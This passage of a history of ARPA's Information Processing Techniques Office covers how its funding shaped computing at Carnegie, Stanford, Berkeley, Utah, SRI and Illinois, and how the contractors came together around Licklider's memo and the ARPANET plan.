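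This harmony depended partly on having plenty of money. In 1965 the Mellon family's foundation gave Carnegie $5 million, including $1.25 million for five years of computing research. The computer scientists decided they did not need the research money and offered it to people elsewhere in the university who wanted to use computers. Newell ran the committee that awarded it and eventually became its only member. By 1991 he thought he would have handled the money quite differently.

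The table shows the main sums that Newell and Norberg discussed. Most are from memory.

| Period | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Carnegie Foundation | $40,000 | Simon's research |
| 1962 | ARPA | $300,000 | Research in information processing |
| 1960s | National Institute of Mental Health | $300,000 to $350,000 a year for seven or eight years | Broad research program led by Newell and Simon |
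| 1965 | Mellon gift | $5 million | A chair for Simon, $1 million for a computer, $1 million toward a building, $1.25 million for research |
| Late 1960s and early 1970s | ARPA | $1.5 million to $1.8 million a year | The department as a whole |

### How the contract became a department

Before 1965, Carnegie had everything a computer science department needs: professors, students, courses, a computer and the right to grant degrees. Its Systems and Communication Sciences program already awarded degrees. When the group wanted to hire a young physicist, the university made him a professor of computation and gave him a post in the computation center.

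The computers came mainly from sources other than ARPA. Carnegie replaced its IBM 650 with a G-20 around 1960 and ordered a large IBM System/360 around 1965. On the G-20, users could edit a program and submit it to the queue from a terminal. This was not full time-sharing, but users no longer had to carry a box of cards to the computer center. The System/360 was supposed to provide time-sharing, but IBM took some time to make it work. ARPA did not try to influence the choice of machine, which had to suit the whole university.

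Carnegie's contribution was small. Newell said the university "never gave us a dime fundamentally," although it paid its share of the computation center and a small part of the department's budget. This made the department easy to create, because no other department had to give up money or positions. Perlis took the proposal through the university's committees. Newell talked to him about it a couple of times but did not remember attending any meetings about it. The university told the Mellon donors that their gift had made the department possible, a claim the computer scientists treated as a joke.

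Newell called the founding of the department a "non-event." Teaching, student support and daily life went on as before. He was exaggerating somewhat, and he conceded that a change in formal status can have large effects over five or ten years. For instance, a department normally outlasts a contract and can replace professors who leave. But ARPA had paid for a working group of teachers and students before the university had to decide whether computer science was a proper subject.

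The department hired across the whole field. Robert Floyd worked on giving programs exact meanings, so that people could reason about what the programs would do. James King used these ideas in a doctoral thesis on program verification, or proving that a program does what its author intended. Newell thought the department was weaker in theory than in other areas, but it had a promising group of young theorists in the late 1960s.

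### Was IPTO trying to create computer science?

When Norberg asked what principles had guided IPTO, Newell replied that its aim at first was "the creation of computer science," under the name of information processing. In his view, Licklider saw how the whole field could develop and expected the country and the military to benefit. Newell thought this set IPTO apart from ARPA's other offices, which did not try to build up a science.

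Newell was not in a good position to know what Licklider intended, because he had not known him in 1962 and had almost no contact with ARPA's officials until about 1970. Licklider's own stated aim, interactive computing, was narrower. Still, Carnegie's contract is some evidence for Newell's view, because it supported theorists and linguists who had little to do with time-sharing. Another possibility is that Licklider trusted a few people at Carnegie and did not mind what else they paid for.

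Newell agreed that the office had been betting on him, Simon and Green. The bet on Green failed. He stepped down as head of the psychology department after a few years, returned to the statistics of psychological testing and moved to Johns Hopkins University. Carnegie's contract supported a whole group, so it continued without him, whereas a contract for his own research might have ended when he left.

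Licklider's interest in time-sharing was much more visible at MIT than at Carnegie. He knew the people at MIT well, and Newell guessed that they talked to him a hundred times as often as people at Carnegie did. Yet Newell believed that MIT's researchers had come up with the ideas for their work on robotics and computer vision themselves, without any plan from ARPA.

Carnegie's single department kept artificial intelligence close to the rest of computer science. This was useful because many programmers distrusted artificial intelligence. Some thought computers should help people, and that trying to make the machines themselves intelligent was slightly immoral. At Carnegie, the same department hired people on both sides of the argument and paid them from the same contract.

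Carnegie was more isolated than MIT and Stanford, which could easily exchange programs because they used the same kinds of Digital Equipment computers. Carnegie had chosen IBM. Its researchers were also interested in psychology, management and programming languages, which Newell said mattered little to their colleagues at MIT and Stanford. Carnegie's isolation began to ease in 1969, when Raj Reddy, who worked on speech recognition, arrived from Stanford with some of its students and software.

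### A computer that ARPA had not approved

Carnegie's researchers regarded ARPA's money as their own once they received it. Around 1970, ARPA held a meeting on how to build a computer for artificial intelligence. Gordon Bell, a computer designer who had joined Carnegie from Digital Equipment, proposed connecting several large, expensive PDP-10s. Nothing came of the idea at first. Some months later, Bell and his colleagues realized that they could use PDP-11 minicomputers, which were new and much cheaper. They started building the machine, called C.mmp, with money from their existing ARPA contract.

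The Carnegie researchers did not tell ARPA that they were building a computer. Newell said it had never occurred to them to ask. Lawrence Roberts was furious when he found out. Most people in the field thought universities could not build computers, because industry would produce something better before a university had finished. ARPA's experience with the ILLIAC IV at Illinois, which Newell called an expensive failure, had strengthened this view. Carnegie replied that it had not asked for extra money, so ARPA had no grounds for complaint.

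C.mmp went ahead and helped change how the department worked. Building a computer took a team with a definite plan, so the department began to organize projects, as Reddy was also doing for speech. The available money also helped to shape the subject of some research. Around 1972 a program manager, Steve Crocker, offered $200,000 for research on formal descriptions of computers. Newell suggested to his colleague William Wulf that they find a way of presenting Wulf's research that would fit, which Newell said he had never done before. The research went well and led to further work on producing compilers automatically.

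### Seven professors and one main funder

By then the department was in trouble. Five or six people, including most of the theorists, left in the late 1960s and around 1970. On Christmas Eve 1970, Perlis told his colleagues that he was going to Yale. Newell remembered that about seven professors remained, not counting Simon.

The three-year funding had also ended. During the Vietnam War, the government looked for money it could use without going back to Congress, and Carnegie was an easy place to save because it had several years of funding already committed. ARPA told the department to submit no new proposals for two or three years and to live on its reserve, which saved it from a sudden loss. Afterwards ARPA paid for one year at a time, and sometimes the department did not know whether it would receive its money until a month or two into the year.

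Newell and his colleagues asked Carnegie's president what the university would do if ARPA's money stopped. They also asked for $100,000 a year that they could save or spend as they chose. They received it for one year and decided that getting it again was not worth the fight.

Joseph Traub, a numerical analyst from Bell Laboratories, became head of the department in 1971 and rebuilt it. He had no experience with ARPA, so Newell handled the contract. But Traub also became a principal investigator, because Newell thought a department head needed authority over the department's largest source of money. The department's listed funding for 1977 to 1979 totaled more than $8 million, of which $6 million came from IPTO.

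## What did it build at Stanford, Berkeley and the smaller sites?

Unlike Carnegie, Stanford never had a single ARPA contract for all of its computing. ARPA mainly funded artificial intelligence there, and the computer science department developed alongside the ARPA projects rather than out of them. At Berkeley, ARPA paid for a time-sharing system that became a commercial product, but the group that built it soon broke up. The University of Utah started with very little and became the leading center of computer graphics. At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Douglas Engelbart's laboratory lost its first year because of a decision by Licklider, but later gave a famous demonstration. The University of Illinois received money for one enormous computer, which arrived late and ran far below its planned speed.

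### Stanford's department and McCarthy's laboratory

George Forsythe, a numerical analyst, built up computer science inside Stanford's mathematics department and then headed the separate department the university created in 1965. John McCarthy arrived from MIT in the fall of 1962. The Digital Equipment Corporation more or less gave him a small PDP-1 computer, and he asked Licklider for a contract to do artificial intelligence research on it.

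Licklider was reluctant to fund McCarthy. McCarthy told Aspray that Licklider was annoyed with him at first, and said the two of them had been too close at BBN. McCarthy suggested sending the proposal to outside reviewers. Licklider did not, but he eventually gave McCarthy a small contract, most of which probably went on students. One of them was Raj Reddy, who wrote his thesis on speech recognition before he moved to Carnegie. Even then, McCarthy also had funding from outside ARPA. He and Patrick Suppes, who wanted to use computers for teaching, obtained a large grant to enlarge the PDP-1 and put a time-sharing system on it. McCarthy thought the grant came from NSF.

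McCarthy soon wanted a much bigger machine, the PDP-6. He hoped to write programs that reasoned by formal logic, which would need a large memory. He also wanted to build robots. Much of the early research on pattern recognition aimed to sort images into categories, but a robot that has to pick up an object needs information about the object's position and parts. In his first proposal, he predicted that within a couple of years a robot would assemble a Heathkit, an electronics kit with parts to wire and solder, but in 1989 he admitted that nobody had yet built one that could.

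McCarthy estimated that a PDP-6 cost about as much as employing one person for thirty years, and he said he set up a large project partly to get the computer. He remembered applying after Ivan Sutherland had replaced Licklider, which fits the March 1965 date of his *Proposal for Expansion of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project*. Sutherland approved a substantial laboratory.

Stanford's own contribution was a nearly finished research laboratory about five miles from campus. A telephone company had been building it, changed its mind and passed it to the university, which did not know what to do with it. McCarthy's group moved in, and he announced the existence of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and appointed himself director. He had little to do with Forsythe or the university's administrators.

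He had little to do with ARPA either. He wrote fairly detailed proposals, but the contracts contained only a short statement of the work. ARPA always gave him less than he asked for and never told him what to leave out. He went to Washington as rarely as he could and preferred to get his money "by mail order."

The contract was for artificial intelligence, and McCarthy took that limit seriously. His laboratory had to build its own time-sharing system, but it had no mandate to do research on time-sharing, so nobody felt obliged to publish papers about it. McCarthy later regretted this, because some of the system's new ideas were lost. He hired graduate students for particular projects and was generous about what counted as relevant, but he never thought of the contract as general support for the department.

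This became awkward when the department hired Donald Knuth and Carnegie's Robert Floyd, two of the best-known people in the theory of programming. McCarthy used laboratory money to support both for their first year. Forsythe had apparently expected him to continue, but McCarthy told him he could not. McCarthy thought Stanford might have won a contract like Carnegie's, which also covered theorists, if someone had asked early enough. He believed Edward Feigenbaum had tried at some point and ARPA had turned him down.

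Stanford's department therefore depended on ARPA to fund its most expensive research and many of the students who did it, but much less to fund the rest of its computer science. Neither McCarthy nor Feigenbaum gave a total budget for the department, so ARPA's share is unknown.

### DENDRAL and its two patrons

Feigenbaum joined Stanford from Berkeley on January 1, 1965, and ARPA kept funding him without a break. With the geneticist Joshua Lederberg he began DENDRAL, a program to do the chemist's job of working out a molecule's structure from mass spectrometer data. A mass spectrometer breaks up the molecules of a substance and records the masses of the fragments. DENDRAL listed the structures consistent with the substance's chemical formula and used chemists' rules to discard unlikely ones. It then predicted the fragments each remaining structure would produce and compared the predictions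 with the measurements. Feigenbaum regarded it as the first expert system, a program that solves specialist problems using knowledge taken from specialists.

The project was small at first, with few programmers or students, and it could use McCarthy's PDP-6. Feigenbaum said ARPA treated his contract much like center-of-excellence money. He could switch to machine learning halfway through the year if he decided it had become the most important problem, even though his proposal had not mentioned it.

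Feigenbaum wanted independence from McCarthy's laboratory, for reasons he called partly logistical and partly political. He told the Charles Babbage Institute that Robert Taylor agreed and divided the money into two contracts, each with its own principal investigator. The documents suggest a less complete separation. In June 1969, near the end of Taylor's time at ARPA, *Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project* (McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues, 1969) applied for both projects together under a single ARPA contract, SD-183. Earnest's *The First Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford* also places both under that contract. Taylor may have given Feigenbaum control of his own budget without giving him a separate contract, or Feigenbaum may have remembered a later change as an earlier one.

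DENDRAL's budget grew at ARPA's suggestion. When Licklider returned to run IPTO in 1974, he told Feigenbaum that his request was half what it should be. Feigenbaum had preferred to avoid attention by letting his budget rise with inflation, but he doubled his request. He remembered his funding going from about $200,000 to $400,000 and eventually to $800,000. The starting figure is probably right, since a 1973 proposal asked ARPA for $200,000 a year.

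Over the years, though, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, gave Feigenbaum's projects more money than ARPA did. It paid for ACME, a time-sharing system that he and Lederberg set up in Stanford's medical school around 1966. It later paid for SUMEX-AIM, a PDP-10 for research on artificial intelligence in medicine and biology. Half of SUMEX-AIM's capacity was for Stanford and half for researchers elsewhere in the country, who reached it over the ARPANET with Licklider's permission. NIH gave SUMEX-AIM and DENDRAL a combined total of at least $1 million a year.

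NIH relied on peer review, and renewing a grant took Feigenbaum about half a year of work. At ARPA he had to keep the officials informed about his research, and they then usually approved his next proposal routinely. NSF was a third possible source of funding, but its typical grant then was $25,000 to $35,000. That might support one research scientist, one student and part of a professor's salary, which was too little for building large experimental programs.

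NIH's peer reviewers approved large, long-lasting grants for DENDRAL, which makes it harder to claim that only ARPA's methods could have produced it. But by then DENDRAL already had ARPA's support and a powerful computer, and it had a medical use that most artificial intelligence research lacked.

By its tenth year, Stanford's artificial intelligence research covered computer vision, robot arms, speech recognition, the mathematical theory of programs and chemistry. McCarthy closed the laboratory as an organization in 1980 because he no longer wanted to raise money for other people, and the heads of its smaller groups were by then established enough to raise their own. ARPA continued to fund McCarthy himself. Stanford University's *Quarterly Management Report* (1980) records a two-year contract for $817,872, running from October 1979.

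### Berkeley's time-sharing system

Feigenbaum had received his first ARPA money after Licklider visited Berkeley. Licklider wanted to start two projects there, one on artificial intelligence under Feigenbaum and one on time-sharing under the well-known computer designer Harry Huskey. Feigenbaum, then a young assistant professor, had never met Licklider and guessed that his former teachers at Carnegie, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had recommended him.

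As Feigenbaum remembered it, Licklider already had MIT working on time-sharing with large computers and wanted Berkeley to try it on a medium-sized one. Licklider was explicit that the two groups would be competitors. This account makes his program sound more deliberate than a description quoted in Computer History Wiki's *Project GENIE*, "just sprinkling money around to schools."

Huskey, who led the time-sharing work, called Project Genie, went to India for a year's sabbatical just after the money arrived. Feigenbaum called this "a kind of crushing blow." David Evans, a recent Berkeley hire, took over. He and Feigenbaum chose the SDS 930, a commercial computer made by Scientific Data Systems. Then Feigenbaum left for Stanford and Evans for Utah.

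The project continued after these departures. Melvin Pirtle and Wayne Lichtenberger directed it, and younger people such as Butler Lampson, Charles Thacker and Peter Deutsch provided much of the technical leadership. They modified the 930 so that several people's programs could share it safely, and wrote an operating system for it. Scientific Data Systems sold the modified machine as the SDS 940.

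Few of ARPA's early projects reached paying customers as quickly as Genie. The Computer History Museum's *Timesharing as a Business* recounts that about 150 companies started selling time-sharing services between 1964 and 1969, and that several used Genie's hardware and software. One of these, Tymshare, became the best-known company in the business. Customers who could not afford a computer could rent time on a 940 over a telephone line.

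A related group at Berkeley attempted a more ambitious system, CAL, which did not succeed. Some of Genie's members started the Berkeley Computer Corporation, which also failed. Several of its designers then joined Xerox's new research center in Palo Alto.

Berkeley also had two rival computer science departments. In the late 1960s the electrical engineering department added computer science to its name, while the College of Letters and Science opened a separate computer science department. The two merged in 1973. This rivalry cannot explain the first departures, because Evans and Feigenbaum left before the second department existed. It may have mattered later, since no one person ran most of Berkeley's computing the way Alan Perlis had run Carnegie's.

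In the 1960s, ARPA's contract at Berkeley paid for one system, under leaders who kept changing. When the system was finished, Berkeley had no laboratory like Project MAC where the designers could stay. The university did not lack ability or prestige, though, and ARPA returned around 1980 to fund work on the Unix operating system.

### Utah's graphics group

In 1965 James Fletcher, the president of the University of Utah, hired Evans to start a computer science program. Evans was a Utah native and had earned his degrees there. The university already had some computing, including a computer center that had opened in 1958 and eventually had a staff of thirty, but it had no established research group.

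Evans chose to concentrate on computer graphics. Lindberg, in *Pioneers on the Digital Frontiers*, presents this as Evans's strategy. A new program could not easily compete with MIT or Stanford across all of computing, so he picked a subject that few others were working on. Taylor, however, remembered suggesting graphics to Evans. Both accounts may be right, since Evans wanted to work on graphics and Taylor wanted to fund it.

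Utah received more money than some histories suggest. Yost's *From a Teapot to Toy Story, and Beyond* gives a figure of $5 million for 1966 to 1972, and calls that far less than half of what Project MAC received. But the cover of the University of Utah's *Graphical Man/Machine Communications* (1971) lists a contract for $5,028,542 that ended in June 1970. A second contract began the next day, and a later report by Evans with the same title puts it at $4,459,016, lasting until June 1973. Together the contracts come to about $9.5 million over seven years, close to the $10 million that Lindberg gives. That is an average of about $1.35 million a year, compared with $1.5 million to $1.8 million for Carnegie and about $2 million for Project MAC at its start, which later grew to more than $3 million.

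Evans used the money and the equipment it bought to recruit. His most important hire was Sutherland, who left Harvard in 1968 and founded a graphics company, Evans and Sutherland, with him that year. Sutherland said the choice of Utah was easy because Evans had seven children to move and he had only two. They brought the engineers Thomas Stockham and Charles Seitz from MIT, along with several students, and recruited other students from French universities.

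Evans was willing to admit students with unusual backgrounds or unimpressive grades. When Al Davis arrived from MIT in 1969 and asked what courses he had to take, Evans told him there weren't any and that he should talk to the faculty and do great research. The field was so new that there was little material for courses.

One of the group's main problems was deciding which parts of an object a viewer can see. A computer can represent a solid object as a set of flat polygons, but if it draws all of them, the ones at the back show through those at the front. Several Utah researchers found ways to remove the hidden parts. Gary Watkins's method, completed around 1970, drew the picture one horizontal line at a time. At each point on a line, the computer had to find the polygon nearest the viewer. Comparing every polygon at every point would have taken too long, so Watkins made use of the fact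 that neighboring lines in a picture usually look almost the same. His program started with the edges that had been visible on the previous line and compared distances only where those edges crossed the new one. If the program could not determine which polygon was in front, it divided that stretch into smaller pieces.

A program using this method took a minute and a half to compute one picture. Watkins designed a special processor that would produce thirty pictures a second, about 2,700 times as fast and enough to make the objects appear to move. As of 1970, the group had simulated this processor but not built it.

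ARPA's contract also funded work that had little to do with drawing solid objects. Stockham's group sharpened photographs and tried to restore distorted musical recordings. Alan Kay, Seitz and others worked on designs for computers that people could use more directly. Carol Withrow wrote a program that let choreographers control a stick figure's hip and knee by drawing curves with an electronic pen. Almost all of this fit the contract's stated general aim of helping people solve problems and work together through computers.

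Many of the methods lasted. Henri Gouraud (1971) and Bui Tuong Phong found ways to shade polygons so that an object looks smoothly curved, and both methods still carry their names. The Utah Computer History Project's *High Performance Analysis* also credits Utah's students with early work on animating hands and faces and on smoothing jagged edges. Some of these students, including Kay and Edwin Catmull, later became prominent in the computer industry.

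The ARPA money had gone by 1975. The department, which the university had formally established in 1973, continued without it.

### Engelbart's laboratory at SRI

SRI did research under contract for governments and companies. Engelbart wanted to use computers to help people handle complicated problems, especially when they worked in groups. He described the idea in a long report in 1962, with Air Force support, and early the next year Licklider agreed to fund him.

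Engelbart had proposed buying his own computer and building a workstation around it. Licklider instead asked him to connect a display to the Q-32, the surplus Air Force computer at SDC in Santa Monica, more than 300 miles away. SDC was still converting the Q-32 to time-sharing, also with ARPA's money. The request puzzled Engelbart, who later described the first year as "very unproductive relative to the purposes and plan of our project."

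Licklider's decision made sense as a test of time-sharing. If a research group could use a distant computer, ARPA would not have to buy one for every group. But Engelbart was studying how a person works closely with a responsive display, so he needed a nearby machine that he could control. Licklider had wanted the same kind of machine for his own research at BBN. The office's informality did not help Engelbart here, because one official's enthusiasm overrode a reasonable plan.

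NASA began to provide substantial money in 1964, when Taylor worked there. Engelbart's group built a workstation around a small Control Data computer that served one person at a time, then moved to a larger computer. ARPA's support grew after Taylor joined IPTO. By 1968 the laboratory had an SDS 940 running Berkeley's time-sharing software, so several people could use its system at once. The SDS 940 was in Engelbart's own building, and it made time-sharing useful to him about five years after Licklider first asked him to use it.

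In December 1968 Engelbart and his colleagues demonstrated the oN-Line System (NLS) at a computer conference in San Francisco, in a session later called "the mother of all demos." Over ninety minutes they edited text on a screen, used a mouse, followed links between documents, and talked by video with colleagues at SRI while both groups worked on the same text. Most computer users at the time still handed in punched cards.

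The laboratory was also among the first four sites on the ARPANET and ran the network's information service. NLS did not become widely used in its original form. SRI sold it to Tymshare in 1977, and Engelbart and about twenty others went with it. He soon found that Tymshare had little interest in further research. Many of his ideas spread through people who had already left for Xerox.

### The ILLIAC IV

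The ILLIAC IV was a different kind of project, whose goal was to build a single expensive machine. Daniel Slotnick, who had moved to the University of Illinois around 1963, wanted to build a computer with 256 processors. All would carry out the same instruction at the same time, each on its own data. This design suits problems such as calculating how air flows around a wing, which require repeating the same arithmetic at thousands of points. ARPA and the university signed a contract in the mid-1960s, and in 1966 the Burroughs Corporation won the job of building the machine.

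| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 256 | 64 |
| Cost | $8 million | $31 million |
| Delivery | Early 1970 | First 64 processors finished in 1972; usable over the ARPANET in late 1975 |
| Speed | About 1 billion operations a second | Estimates from 15 million to 75 million |

Planners had expected to pay about $31,000 for each processor, but ARPA paid about $480,000, roughly fifteen times as much. The Computer History Museum's *Parallel Processing* gives the cost and processor figures.

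Each processor was designed to add two numbers in 240 billionths of a second, so the planned 256 processors could have done just over a billion additions a second. With only 64 processors, the limit fell to about 267 million, and because the machine ran at half its intended speed, it fell again to about 133 million. Estimates of the actual speed are even lower. Computer History Museum's *ILLIAC IV Processing Element* gives 75 million, while others give 50 million or 15 million. Some of these are probably peak rates and others are rates on real programs, which could rarely keep every processor busy.

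The ILLIAC IV never ran at Illinois. Students believed the military would use it to design nuclear weapons, and ARPA and the university feared protesters would damage it. It went to NASA's Ames Research Center in California, in 1971 according to the museum or 1972 according to The Chip Letter's *ILLIAC IV Supercomputer*. Engineers there spent about three years correcting its faults.

NASA used the machine to simulate aircraft designs that would otherwise have needed a wind tunnel, and it showed that a computer of this type could work. But only a quarter of it was built, at almost four times the original price of the whole machine and more than three times what ARPA spent at Utah in seven years.

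### Why did the sites turn out so differently?

| Site | Leadership | Support from the institution | ARPA money | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | McCarthy and Feigenbaum stayed for decades | A building, and a department that hired widely | DENDRAL about $200,000 a year, later more; laboratory total unclear | A strong department and several independent groups |
| Berkeley | Three leaders gone or absent within about two years | Two competing departments from the late 1960s | Total unclear; one main system | A commercial computer; the group dispersed |
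| Utah | Evans led both contracts | The president hired him to start a program | About $9.5 million, 1966–73 | A department and a new research field |
| SRI | Engelbart throughout | A contract research institute without degree students of its own | From 1963 into the 1970s, alongside NASA | Influential ideas; a system sold in 1977 |
| Illinois (ILLIAC IV) | Slotnick | The machine left before it ran | $31 million | One unreliable computer and a proven design |

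What the money was for seems to have mattered more than the size of the award, which explains little about the results. Illinois had the most expensive project and the most disappointing result, while Feigenbaum began DENDRAL with a few people and someone else's computer. At Utah, a student whose project failed could start another under the same contract. But the ILLIAC IV, the Illinois project, had to work as a whole, and by the time its costs were clear, most of the money could not be used for anything else.

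Stable leadership helps explain why Berkeley and Utah differed, especially since Evans worked at both. At Berkeley he was briefly filling in for someone else. At Utah he could choose the subject, the faculty and the students, and the university wanted a department. But a long-serving leader was not enough, as Engelbart's later difficulties show. His laboratory could not hire permanent professors or award doctorates, so it depended on continuing contracts in a way that Utah's department did not.

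Seven years of funding seems to have been enough for Utah, because it gave several groups of students time to finish doctorates and the university time to take on a department that continued after ARPA's support ended. Genie produced its system faster but left Berkeley with less to build on.

Utah's success is harder to explain than Berkeley's dispersal or the ILLIAC IV's overruns. Yost credits Evans's taste for "odd ducks" and thinks it helped to be away from the elite universities, where people might have taken fewer risks. His evidence comes largely from successful graduates' recollections at a reunion, and he acknowledges the risk of selection bias. Utah also had Sutherland, modern equipment and a field so new that one good thesis could change it. These advantages all arrived within about three years, and ARPA did not fund a second graphics center of the same scale without them to compare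 with Utah.

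## How did the contractors become a community?

By 1963 IPTO was paying groups on both coasts to build similar systems, and each group had its own computer and way of working. Licklider encouraged the groups to share their plans and started a yearly meeting for their principal investigators, the researchers who led the funded projects. Robert Taylor later added a conference for graduate students. Many of the same people then had to work together on the ARPANET.

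### Licklider's 1963 memo

On April 23, 1963, six months after he arrived at ARPA, Licklider had to postpone a meeting in Palo Alto by about a week. His long, rambling letter of apology, *Memorandum for Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network* (1963), also explained what he wanted to discuss. He sent it to seventeen people, including Fano, Corbató and Minsky at MIT, Perlis and Newell at Carnegie, McCarthy at Stanford and Engelbart at SRI. All but the two at Carnegie worked in California or Massachusetts.

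Licklider argued that each researcher needed more software and equipment than he could create by himself in a reasonable time. Several were about to write compilers, debugging programs and time-sharing systems. He asked them to show each other their plans before finalizing them, so they could see who depended on whom and where a shared convention would help. He did not want rigid rules, but many choices in designing a computer language are arbitrary, and he saw no point in every center inventing its own symbol for the same simple command. If the centers agreed on such things, someone who had learned one system would find the next one easier to learn.

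He illustrated this with an imaginary research project, much like his own work on hearing. A user at SDC in Santa Monica wants to fit curves to data on how well people hear signals through noise, but has no good program for drawing graphs. He searches the local files, then those of the other centers, and finds a suitable program at Berkeley. It is in a different programming language from his own, so the system has to link the two. None of the available curves fits well enough, so he writes a new program and files it for others to use. If he gives it a name that breaks the network's rules, he would like the system to flag it.

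Licklider also asked for technical help. He wanted to know whether Perlis had solved a problem in recompiling programs after small changes. He worried that computers like MIT's would be too slow at moving users' programs in and out of memory, which would make time-sharing nearly useless. He turned to military needs last, just before he left to catch a plane, and wrote that the military needed solutions to many of the same problems. He hoped the researchers would find enough advantage in cooperating to solve them anyway. ARPA could deal separately with problems that arose only in military use.

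People have disagreed about what kind of network Licklider meant. In his 2008 Computer History Museum interview, Taylor said he had read the memo as describing a network of principal investigators, though he allowed that Licklider might also have meant computers. The text supports both readings. Licklider was immediately asking people to coordinate their work, but he also discussed how one center's computer would interpret requests from another, and imagined connecting at least four large machines. He did not expect such a network soon. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Intergalactic Network*, he later called the name "intentionally grandiloquent" and said that getting time-sharing to work was all the office could manage.

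The memo does not seem to have made the centers' systems much more alike. Later in the decade, Carnegie still could not easily exchange programs with MIT and Stanford. The researchers had good reasons to do things differently, since they had different computers and were each trying to get a new kind of system running. But the memo showed seventeen people that their funder regarded them as a group.

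### Meetings and late nights

Licklider started the annual contractors' meeting, as Taylor confirmed in his 1988 Computer History Museum interview. He also encouraged researchers to visit each other and used computer society conferences to bring them together. Telepolis quotes him recalling that "we would get our gang together," stay up late talking and perhaps drink a little. He thought a mixture of competition and cooperation had turned a collection of bright people into a field.

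One conversation of this kind may have influenced the ARPANET. In November 1964 Licklider, who had left ARPA for IBM, took a train with Ivan Sutherland, Lawrence Roberts and other ARPA researchers to a conference in Hot Springs, Virginia. Roberts remembered having no strong direction in his research at the time. Licklider argued for his intergalactic network, and Roberts decided that connecting computers was the most challenging thing to work on next.

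Taylor did not believe this. He said Roberts's publications showed that Roberts was working on graphics and had no plans to build a network. Roberts ran a test in the mid-1960s that sent data between computers at Lincoln Laboratory and SDC, but Taylor said the idea was his own and that Roberts was not very enthusiastic about it. The two accounts are partly compatible. A conversation could have interested Roberts in networks without persuading him to give up graphics, and that interest would help explain why Taylor thought of him for the job. But both men were speaking long after the ARPANET had become famous, and each had a stake in who got the credit.

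These groups cooperated partly because they liked each other and partly because they shared a funder. Taylor was paying for the work at both Lincoln and SDC, and he said this was why he could ask them to run the test. The result was encouraging because errors on long-distance telephone lines were not a serious obstacle.

### The network plan meets resistance

After Charles Herzfeld approved the network in February 1966, Taylor visited the contractors one at a time to tell them about it. Some were enthusiastic. Others asked whether they would have to give up some of their computer's time to outsiders. Taylor called this reaction "provincial." It was also understandable, because time-sharing systems slowed down as more people used them, and a laboratory that had spent years getting its own system to work had little reason to share it.

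Roberts brought the plan to the annual contractors' meeting at the University of Michigan in early 1967. By then he had asked Frank Westervelt of that university to write a paper on the conventions the computers would need, such as how to check for errors and identify users. He had also been considering how to connect the machines. History of Computer Communications' *Planning the ARPANET* describes the choices he faced:

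- **A direct line between every pair of computers** would quickly become absurd. Fifteen computers would need 105 lines, and a hundred would need 4,950.
- **A star** would connect every computer to one large switch, so fifteen computers would need only fifteen lines. Engineers understood this design well, but the switch would get overloaded if it had to handle many short messages, which is what people working interactively produce.
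- **A distributed network** would pass each message from one site to the next until it reached its destination. In theory this suited short messages best, but nobody had built one.

Taylor remembered that Roberts favored a large central machine somewhere in the middle of the country. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, Roberts instead proposed connecting all the large computers directly, and the investigators did not want to use their machines to run the network. The wiki dates the design session to April 1967, while Taylor thought the Michigan meeting took place before the spring.

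Taylor was nervous about having a central controller, but he did not overrule Roberts, whom he had spent most of a year trying to recruit. He discussed the problem separately with Licklider and with Wesley Clark, who preferred small computers to large ones. Near the end of the meeting, Clark told Taylor in a note that he knew what to do. Taylor got him to explain on the way to the airport, with Roberts in the car. Clark asked why the network needed central control at all, and suggested putting a small computer at each site to handle communication.

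Clark proposed building the network from the small machines alone, which ARPA called interface message processors (IMPs), and joining them by telephone lines. Each site's own computer would connect only to its local IMP. When a computer sent a message, its IMP would split the message into short pieces and pass them from IMP to IMP. The IMP at the other end would put the message back together and deliver it. ARPA could therefore design one network without adapting it to every kind of computer its contractors owned.

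The details of the ride come from memories recorded some twenty years later. Taylor thought Licklider might have been in the car, while *Planning the ARPANET* lists David Evans as the fourth passenger. Taylor could not tell whether Clark had worked out the idea beforehand or thought of it on the spot. If Clark was right about the note, he had the idea before they left. Clark believed somebody else would have thought of it given a little more time.

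The new design resolved only some of the contractors' objections. They no longer had to use their computers to route other people's messages, but they still had to share them with outside users. Each site also had to write software to connect its computer to its IMP. Licklider remembered that Roberts wanted ten or fifteen percent of every group's effort, because a network with only a few sites would not be useful enough for him to learn much from it. At MIT, Licklider supported the network, but most of his colleagues were more interested in their own research.

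Roberts and Taylor began with sites willing to do the work. At UCLA, Leonard Kleinrock wanted to measure how the network performed. Engelbart wanted to run the network's information service at SRI, and Evans offered programmers at Utah. Taylor could not remember why they had chosen the University of California at Santa Barbara as the fourth site, but he thought they had wanted the first sites to be fairly close together. MIT had plenty of programmers, but Taylor did not want to take them away from other ARPA-funded work.

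### Graduate students without their supervisors

Taylor also started a meeting for graduate students from the groups ARPA funded, which the principal investigators did not attend. He sent Barry Wessler to represent the office because Wessler was the only person there under thirty. In a 1988 interview, James Pelkey suggested to Taylor that the first meeting was in 1967, and Taylor said it could have been. But Wessler did not join the office until early 1968, according to *Planning the ARPANET*, so either the first meeting was later or somebody else represented the office.

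Taylor did not tell Pelkey why he kept the supervisors away. Students probably found it easier to admit that something was not working, or to criticize a well-known professor's approach, without the people who would judge their dissertations in the room. They could also get to know students at other universities without depending on their advisers' friendships.

Alan Kay was a graduate student at Utah in the late 1960s. In *The Power Of The Context* (2004), a speech accepting an engineering prize, he said Taylor's yearly conference helped bring students into the wider research community. Kay thought the general attitude was that students were "world-class researchers who didn't have PhDs yet," and he remembered how well other laboratories treated them when they visited. At SRI, Bill English, who had invented the mouse with Engelbart, would stop what he was doing to show them everything. At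 Carnegie, William Wulf took an interest in other people's students as well as his own.

Kay was sharing the prize with Taylor, so he could be expected to speak generously, and students who had a worse time were unlikely to give such speeches. Still, some of his account is specific enough to be useful evidence. He became interested in children's education after hearing Minsky speak and then seeing Seymour Papert try out a programming language called LOGO with schoolchildren. This changed the direction of his career, and he went on to design computer languages for children. Soon after Kay finished his doctorate, Roberts put him in charge of a committee on a computer for artificial intelligence research. Its members included Minsky and Gordon Bell, who were much more senior. Kay found the arrangement "weird" but said they dealt with it gracefully.

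### The Network Working Group

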